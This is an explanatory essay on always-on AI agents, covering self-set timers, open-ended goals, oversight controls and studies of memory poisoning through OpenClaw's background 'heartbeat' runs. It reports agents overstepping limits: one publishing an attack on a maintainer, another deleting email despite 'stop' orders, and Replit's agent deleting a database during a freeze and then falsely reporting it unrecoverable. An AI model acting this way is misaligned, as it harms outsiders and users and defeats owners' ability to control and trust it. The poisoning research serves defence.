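Suppose the bank details on the new invoice differ from last month's. The assistant asks the owner about them on Wednesday and gets no answer. If it has a tool for setting timers, it can set one to wake it at seven on Thursday and check for a reply. Without that tool, it may do nothing until some other event wakes it, and the bill could be overdue by then.

Thursday's run serves the owner's purpose, but the assistant started it in response to its own decision on Wednesday. Each run can set a timer for the next, so the work may continue indefinitely after the owner's last message. Runs can also multiply, and if every run set two timers, one run would lead to 1,024 runs ten rounds later.

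A limit on the number of waiting timers would prevent this growth. The software could also record which of the owner's instructions each timer came from, even if several runs came in between. She could then trace any run back to something she had asked for, and cancelling that instruction would cancel all the timers that followed from it. Allowing self-set timers only for reading information and for sending her reminders would keep much of their value and pose less risk.

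The assistant also needs a record of why it set the timer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In long tasks, the software may replace older messages in the window with a condensed version. Anthropic keeps the full session log of its Managed Agents outside the window, so an agent can go back to earlier events or resume where it stopped reading.

Suppose the owner wrote "never pay an account I haven't confirmed" three weeks ago, and a summary shortened this to "be careful with accounts". The stored log would still contain her exact words, but they would help only if the assistant looked them up. If she could set the same limit in the payment tool, it would apply whether or not the assistant remembered it.

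### A goal that is never finished

Finally, the owner replaces her instruction about bills with a general one to keep the firm's finances healthy. The assistant stores this goal and checks the accounts against it each time it runs. A timer she set for supplier invoices can now lead the assistant to write to a customer who is late in paying. Even if she knows what started a run, she can predict little about what the assistant will do in it.

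Schedules, event triggers and self-set timers all weaken the rule that a response-only agent starts only when a person asks. A goal like keeping finances healthy also removes the agent's stopping point, because the work is never finished. The agent would have no stopping point even if the owner started every run herself by typing "carry on" each morning.

OpenAI's dots, always-on agents launched on 29 September 2026, work towards stored goals. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a user gives a dot a goal and some context, and it can make progress between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, gives the example of a television that costs $300 less a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices this, checks the shop's price-matching policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents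 work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

In both examples the dot found the task and the person decided whether it would take effect, which is grade 3 on the scale of initiative. A company chose these examples, so they don't show how many unhelpful proposals users received for each useful one.

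One research prototype doesn't need events either. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) presents an open-source system, developed with MIT, in which the agent runs continuously. It keeps generating thoughts about whatever it finds interesting, and follows a checklist only if it has written one. A person's message joins the stream of thoughts as another observation instead of starting a session. A rule about what may start a run would almost never apply, because the first run never ends. The owner could control such an agent only by limiting what it can do or by shutting it down.

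### Cheaper runs

Anthropic gives two reasons why always-on agents became more popular in 2026. The first is that newer models are better at judging what users intend and when to check with them. But the tests by Pei and colleagues showed that these models still make many mistakes.

The second reason is cost, which has fallen most for long tasks. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. On typical work, it cost 40% less. The same budget would pay for about 4.5 times as many long tasks, or 1.7 times as many typical ones.

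These savings affect oversight because an always-on agent can run as often as its owner or developer will pay for, while a response-only agent runs only when someone asks. Lower prices can therefore increase the amount of unsupervised work even if nobody changes a rule or setting.

Falling costs can quickly widen access to always-on agents, as happened with OpenAI's dots. OpenAI first offered dots only on its more expensive plans. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman attributed this to the amount of computing they needed and the wish to learn how people would use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and said that efficiency gains had made this possible.

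### Reading without being asked

When their users are busy elsewhere, OpenAI's dots look through connected apps for ways to help. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that dots use read-only tools for this, and Reynar gives the same account. This unprompted research falls between grades 3 and 4 of initiative. A read-only tool can fetch an email or a bank statement but has no function for sending or paying, so a dot can't use it to do either, even if the model misunderstands its user.

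The limit does not seem to cover everything a dot does while its user is away. Keverenge describes dots that complete the next steps of a project and update presentations when plans change, and neither is possible with read-only tools alone. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations. A dot's permissions appear to depend on whether the user has assigned the work, not on whether the user is present. If so, the wording of a goal matters a great deal. An owner who has told her dot to look after supplier bills may have authorised actions that it could not take if it had come across the bills itself.

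Read-only work also has effects. A web search, for example, sends the search terms to another company. More importantly for oversight, what the agent reads at night shapes what it proposes in the morning. Limiting the agent to read-only tools gives the owner time to stop a bad payment but doesn't help her recognise one. The agent can't pay a forged invoice with those tools, but it can turn the invoice into a neat payment proposal, which she may approve because the five above it were fine.

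Users of OpenAI's dots can set Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. Some tasks, such as changing a password, are always left to the user. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions a separate check before dots act. Users can watch, stop or redirect background work in an activity view, and can pause a dot at any time. The activity view and pausing let users notice and stop an action, provided somebody looks at the screen before it is complete.

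Users may decide to start such an agent with very little thought. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, tapped the dots tab in the ChatGPT app one day, completed an easy setup and began to receive observations without entering anything else. Ortiz found them impressive, though one reporter's experience is weak evidence of their average quality. It does show that a small request can start an agent that keeps working by itself.

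When dots launched, Enterprise customers had them only if an administrator switched them on, Keverenge reported. From 18 November, according to OpenAI, eligible workspaces have them unless an administrator opts out. Employees still have to create a dot and connect their apps.

### Other products and written rules

The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent decides which tools it can use and which actions need approval. The builder can require the agent to ask before sensitive steps such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. This requirement depends on the type of action, so it can apply equally to a run that an employee requested and one that a timer started. But it is optional, and a builder who wants a report to go out every Friday without anyone present has a reason to leave it off.

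Workspace agents also give organisations some means of oversight that an individual wouldn't have. Administrators can inspect each agent's configuration and runs, and can suspend an agent. OpenAI's accounting team has an agent that prepares parts of the monthly accounts and papers showing the inputs and control totals a reviewer needs. These papers could help people judge the work, which a record of the agent's actions alone may not do. OpenAI doesn't report how many errors its reviewers catch with them.

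Dots have many competitors. Meta launched Muse a few weeks before them, and Keverenge says Meta has similar ambitions for it to act across people's apps. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a short summary of a longer article, also lists Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot. It reports that the companies differ in how users approve risky actions and how much of an agent's log users can see. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the label "always-on" about what an agent may do before somebody approves it.

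Developers also publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its own, the Model Spec, as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that it keeps revising. Such a document can influence what a model does once it is running, but what starts the model depends on the timers and triggers that a developer or user has set up. Even a rule as plain as "act only on instructions" would need to specify whether a schedule set last year, or a timer the model set for itself, counts as an instruction.

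### The same checks for every run

Someone could reply that the trigger doesn't matter as long as unprompted runs pass the same checks as direct commands. On this view, whether €1,840 may go to a particular account doesn't depend on what started the run. A single set of checks would also protect the owner during long runs she had requested herself, which a rule about triggers would not.

The forged timber invoice gives this view some support. Suppose the payment tool checks only that the supplier's name is familiar and that the sum is below €2,000. The forgery passes, whether an email started the run or the owner typed "pay the timber people". If the tool also refuses any account number that she hasn't confirmed, it stops the forgery in both cases, so in this example the right check protects her better than making the assistant wait.

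But the same check can work less well when nobody has made a request. The automated check in Claude Code, for example, searches the user's messages for consent. When an email starts the run, there is no new message from the user, so such a check must rely on a standing instruction that may be months old. A veto period also protects the owner only if she is awake to use it.

The number of runs also affects how much harm gets past a check. Suppose a response-only assistant takes 1,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and a check misses 11% of the dangerous ones, as Claude Code's did in the experiment with planted commands. About four dangerous actions a year get through. If an always-on assistant takes 5,000 actions a day under the same check, about 20 get through, and the owner suffers five times as much harm. Event triggers could widen the gap by exposing the assistant to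 more messages from people who want to mislead it.

So unprompted runs need at least the same checks as commands, and the checks should take the trigger into account. In the workshop, the software might give each run only the permissions that suit whatever started it:

| What started the run | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| A message from the owner | Make the payment she asked for |
| Her schedule | Pay up to €2,000 to accounts she has confirmed |
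| An email from outside | Read, draft and notify her |
| A timer that the assistant set | No more than the run that set the timer |

Without the last row, a run started by an outsider's email could set a timer that later starts another run with permission to pay. The arrangement delays some payments. An invoice that arrives on Sunday has to wait for Wednesday's scheduled run, but this rarely matters if the bill isn't due until Friday.

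Limiting permissions by trigger mainly prevents outsiders from choosing when money can leave the account. It doesn't solve the whole problem, because Wednesday's run, which is allowed to pay, will read the same emails. A forged message that can mislead the assistant on Sunday can also mislead it on Wednesday, so the check on account numbers is still essential.

### What the public record shows

Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent has checks of this kind. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded which parts of an agent's surrounding software each document clearly showed. The last column relates those parts to the abilities an overseer needs.

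| Part of the system | Clearly visible in | Ability it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 of 63 | Knowing what the agent can do |
| Monitoring traces (records of its actions) | 37 | Noticing |
| Where checkpoints come | 6 | Stopping in time |
| Whether an independent party checks the result | 4 | Judging |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | Undoing |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | None directly |

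The documents are thus much more informative about what agents do than about how anyone could stop or reverse it. Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, checking falls to the surrounding software and, too often, back to the user after the damage is done. A detailed log helps the workshop owner reconstruct how a payment went to the wrong account, but only after the money has gone.

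These counts don't measure how many agents lack checkpoints or recovery, because a company may have controls it doesn't describe in public, and a researcher studying how models choose tools has little reason to discuss refunds. The documents also cover agents in general, including many that wait for a request. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to examine, so the sample isn't representative. However, choosing detailed documents should have made checkpoints easier to find, and they found the same imbalance after accounting for the type of source.

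They recommend tracing a single action from the permission behind it to its repair, because a product can have every control on a list without connecting them. It might ask for confirmation before deleting a file but not before sending a message, or be able to restore a database but not recall an email. They also point out that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". OpenAI's television example does better here because the dot asks before it starts the refund request.

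An agent may also harm someone other than the person who set it up. If the workshop's assistant flags a customer's payment as late and sends a demand to the wrong address, the owner has a log, a pause button and perhaps an undo function, but the recipient has none of these. The recipient may not know that an agent sent the demand or whom to ask for a correction, and would be in the same position if the owner had asked the assistant to send it.

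## Security tests and incidents involving unprompted agents

An agent that may only read while its owner is away can still pick up a false claim and rely on it days later, in work its owner requests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, measured how often this happened in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, chat and other services. Outside the laboratory, agents have also deleted data and bothered strangers, sometimes after a person's request and sometimes unprompted.

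### Reading that the user never sees

OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that periodically wakes the agent to check things such as an inbox, a news feed or a discussion site. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, from 24 January 2026, these checks ran in the same session as the user's conversation, and the model processed each wake-up much as it would a message from the user. The chat window did not show the wake-up or the tool calls that followed, and if the agent decided that nothing needed attention, the software also hid its reply. Whatever the agent had read could therefore stay in its context without the user seeing it.

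Zhang and colleagues describe a path from exposure to memory to behaviour. Suppose the workshop's assistant checks a woodworking forum at night and reads that the timber supplier has changed banks (exposure). The claim stays in the session (short-term memory), and the assistant may later copy it into the notes it keeps for future sessions (long-term memory). Three weeks later the owner herself starts a payment run by typing "pay the timber people", and the assistant uses the account number from the forum (behaviour). A defence that looks for prompt injection might miss the forum post, because it contains no hidden instructions.

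To test this path, the researchers needed a place where agents would come across false claims. Moltbook, a discussion site used mostly by AI agents, was an obvious candidate, but posting there would have misled other people's agents, and the site's own traffic would have blurred the results. They instead built MissClaw, an isolated replica that reuses Moltbook's open-source code, and reset it between runs. They planted nine false claims, three in each of these areas:

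- **Software security:** posts recommended versions of real programs that have known security flaws.
- **Finance:** posts recommended invented cryptocurrency services with hidden weaknesses over safer ones.
- **Academic references:** posts discussed papers that don't exist.

The agents later got ordinary questions, such as which version to install. An answer counted as misled if it gave the bad option without mentioning the risk. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, which also judged the answers. The researchers checked a sample by hand.

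In the first study, the question came straight after the heartbeat run, in the same session. The researchers gave the agents five personalities. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the bold agent was misled in 61% of cases and the sceptical one in 17%, with an average of 47% across the five. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status. Letting the agents search the web lowered the average only to 44%, partly because they didn't always search and sometimes believed the post even when they did.

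The second study tested whether a false claim would carry over into a new session. After the heartbeat run and some unrelated tasks, the user either asked the agent, in one of four ways, to save what it had learned, or didn't ask. A third study repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones.

| The user's request to save | One post: claim saved | One post: misled later | One in 20: claim saved | One in 20: misled later |
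|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Instruction to review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The highest rates, reported in the paper's abstract, are 61% of answers misled in the same session, 91% of false claims saved, and 76% of answers misled in a later session. The last two rates come from runs with the strongest request to save and a heartbeat that sent the agent straight to the false post. When the post was among 19 others, the share of claims saved fell to 29% and the share of later answers misled fell to 18%. The percentages imply 45 runs in each cell of the table, so 18% is eight runs. When the agent had web search, the share of later answers misled fell from 76% to 42% with the direct heartbeat,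 and from 18% to 11% with the post among 19 others.

The row of zeros shows that agents with no false claim in memory didn't give the bad answers anyway, and that in this experiment the claims reached long-term memory only when a person's request followed an unprompted run. A user who says "save anything useful from this week" doesn't know that the week includes a forum post she never saw. The zeros don't guarantee safety elsewhere, because some OpenClaw configurations also save notes automatically before condensing a long conversation.

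OpenClaw has changed since January. A fix proposed in February would remove heartbeat exchanges from the session's transcript if they found nothing, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared session remains a risk. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation as of October 2026, the timer still runs in the main session by default, usually every 30 minutes. Users can give each heartbeat a fresh session, but this option is off by default. Some results that the agent doesn't show the user still carry over into the user's next exchange with it. But the default instructions are now narrow, and the agent reviews an inbox regularly only if somebody sets that up. A new installation therefore probably reads less outside material without being asked than the tested one did, but nobody has published new rates.

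### Three possible remedies

Zhang and colleagues contrast the heartbeat with a search the user requests. If the workshop owner asks whether the timber supplier has changed banks, the assistant will probably link to the forum post, and she can see that a stranger wrote it. If the assistant reads the post during an unprompted run, it may repeat the claim weeks later as fact, without a link. This difference is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because no agent read the same posts at a user's request.

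Stopping all unprompted runs would close the heartbeat path completely, but it would also stop the assistant from noticing a real change of bank details and leave other ways into memory open. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the false material arrives in the result of a tool call during one task and can affect later tasks, with no background run involved. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies contamination from a single document, which could be a brochure the owner has asked her assistant to summarise. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents were easier to exploit if they wrote to memory and retrieved from it more aggressively.

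Giving unprompted runs a separate memory more directly addresses the fault in OpenClaw's design, which is that material the agent reads without the user seeing it ends up in the user's conversation. The forum post would stay out of the session in which the owner gives orders. A background run still has to report something to be useful, and "the timber supplier has changed banks" is the sort of news she would want. With separate memory, that news could reach her only as a visible message, which she could question. A fresh session doesn't provide this separation if the background run can still write to the notes that her own sessions read.

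The third remedy is to record where each memory came from. How well this works seems to depend on how the software uses the record. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a system that ranked memories from untrusted sources lower when retrieving them, and found that in one condition it did no better than no defence. The paper concludes that a penalty large enough to resist an attacker who can shape the text would also shut out all other untrusted material. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) instead used the source to cap how much trust a memory could earn. This resisted false entries better than judging entries by their content, because a confident tone can make a false entry look trustworthy.

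The record of where information came from must also stay accurate when the agent writes its own notes. An assistant that summarises a forum post may store the summary as its own knowledge. Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that the software must permanently record the origin when it first writes the memory, and that the origin must limit what the memory can authorise. In Louck's tests on eight models, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against this design.

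The heartbeat results support separate memory and software-enforced source records more than they support a ban on unprompted runs. With both in place, a memory marked "from a forum" in the workshop could prompt a warning but could not supply an account number for a payment, whoever had started the run. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues list such remedies without testing them. Relying on the owner to read the source labels herself has less support. *Hidden in Memory* did not evaluate user review as a defence, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that was in plain view.

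### Two agents that nobody had asked

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, according to his account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). In February 2026 he closed a code submission from an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice (Willison, 2026). The rule kept the agent's code out of matplotlib but did not restrict what the agent published elsewhere.

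Shambaugh investigated the attack on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The attack, about 1,100 words long, appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active day and night. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and a later post there quotes their explanation. The operator had told the agent to create timers for almost everything and to manage them itself. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack and said they hadn't read it before it was published.

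If the operator's account is true, the agent was probably working on timers it had set for itself when it reacted to a maintainer's decision. A response-only rule would have prevented the attack, unless the operator had typed "deal with the comments" and the agent had written the same post in reply. The rule would also have ended the agent's activity sooner, since the operator left it running for six days after the attack. But nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. In the last two cases, the rule would have made no difference.

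AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, gives a group of agents a shared goal and lets them work on it for hours a day. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message in which a staff member set the goal on 22 December 2025. The agents were to perform as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week, and an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. They carefully checked that each email had been sent, which was easier to verify than whether the recipient wanted it.

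On Christmas Day one of the project's agents, running on Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike to thank him for his work, which includes helping to create the programming language Go. Pike responded furiously on social media. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the event from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address in the records of a code change and sent the email within about six minutes, over several short sessions. It was the 59th email in the agent's Sent folder. After two other well-known programmers complained, the project's staff told the agents to stop writing to people who hadn't contacted them first.

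Whether a response-only rule would have prevented this depends on what counts as a request. A person had asked for acts of kindness, so a rule that accepts a week-long goal as one request would have changed nothing. If each email had required a new request, the agent would have emailed Pike only if somebody had chosen to write to him. Requiring staff to restart the work each morning might have shortened the episode, but two agents had already sent 35 thank-you emails between them by the end of the first day, according to the project's AI-written summary. The logs were public throughout, so people could have noticed the problem, but the ban came only after recipients objected.

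Willison returned to the subject in May 2026, after agents in another experiment sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct mistaken orders the agents had placed. He argues that a human should be involved in any outgoing action that affects other people. This rule would apply to both requested and unrequested runs. Human review might still not have stopped the email to Pike, because the reviewer would have had to go through 58 similar emails first.

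### Two agents at work for their users

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, was using OpenClaw to archive old email. She then asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window. The software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her restriction, and the agent began deleting email.

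Screenshots in Futurism's *Safety Last* show Yue's attempts to halt the agent, including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it and end the program. Commenters said that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which is the word "stop" on its own. If they are right, her control over the agent depended on wording that few people would get right in an emergency. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". The same arrangement had worked when she tried it on a small test inbox.

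A response-only rule would have made no difference to Yue, because she started the run herself. She knew what it was for, had set a clear limit and noticed the problem while it was happening, but still could not stop the agent in time. A tool that could read and label email but not delete it would have protected her even after the agent lost her instruction.

Replit sells a coding agent to people who may not be programmers. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out in July 2025 and had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of his trial. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and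 called it unacceptable.

Lemkin was using the agent on his own project, so a response-only rule would probably have made no difference here either. The freeze failed because it was an instruction to the model and the software didn't enforce it. Among other changes, Replit began separating development databases from live ones and announced a planning-only mode. That mode resembles the advice-only systems Karnofsky favoured and restricts what an agent may do during a run, whoever started it. The agent's false report that the data couldn't be recovered also mattered, because a user who believes such a report may not try to recover it.

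| Incident | What started the work | Effect of a response-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Probably the agent's own timers, then the rejection of its code | Probably prevented it |
| Email to Rob Pike | A goal that staff had set three days earlier | None, or prevented it, depending on what counts as a request |
| Deletion of Yue's email | Her request | None |
| Deletion of the Replit database | Lemkin's work with the agent | Probably none |

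Both agents that took a harmful action nobody had asked for troubled strangers, while the two working for their users damaged the users' own data. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that people who type a request are usually thinking about their own files, while an agent with a broad goal and an internet connection can find other people to involve. If that is right, making agents wait for requests would protect outsiders more than the agents' owners.

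### Why incident reports can't give rates

Such cases can't establish whether unprompted agents are more dangerous, because the reports don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a database held 60 incidents from requested runs and 40 from unprompted ones. If people had requested ten million runs and timers and events had started one million, the rates would be 6 and 40 per million, making unprompted runs almost seven times as risky. If the numbers of runs were reversed, the rates would be 60 and 4 per million, making requested runs 15 times as risky.

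Publicity also affects which cases people hear about. Yue's post drew nearly ten million views, partly because she works on AI safety. Someone at a small firm who loses a few hundred emails is more likely to restore a backup than contact a journalist. Strangers who receive unwanted messages have more reason to complain publicly than owners have to disclose their own mistakes, which could make unprompted agents look worse than they are.

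The incident records are thin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), on Yue's case, rests on one press report, and the editors created it almost four months after the event. It describes an attempt to delete her emails, while the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the deletion of hundreds. Neither description mentions that Yue had started the run herself, so a researcher who used only these summaries to sort incidents by trigger could easily misclassify this one.

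Incident databases will rarely record some kinds of harm. If an assistant recommends a flawed program because of a forum post it read overnight, its owner is unlikely to learn why, so memory contamination of the kind Zhang and colleagues studied would go unreported. Harm from an assistant's failure to speak up is just as hard to see, because nobody files an AI incident report when a response-only assistant doesn't mention an overdue invoice. A company that hosts agents could get better data from its own logs by recording what started each run and having reviewers check a random sample of runs with each type of trigger for harmful actions.
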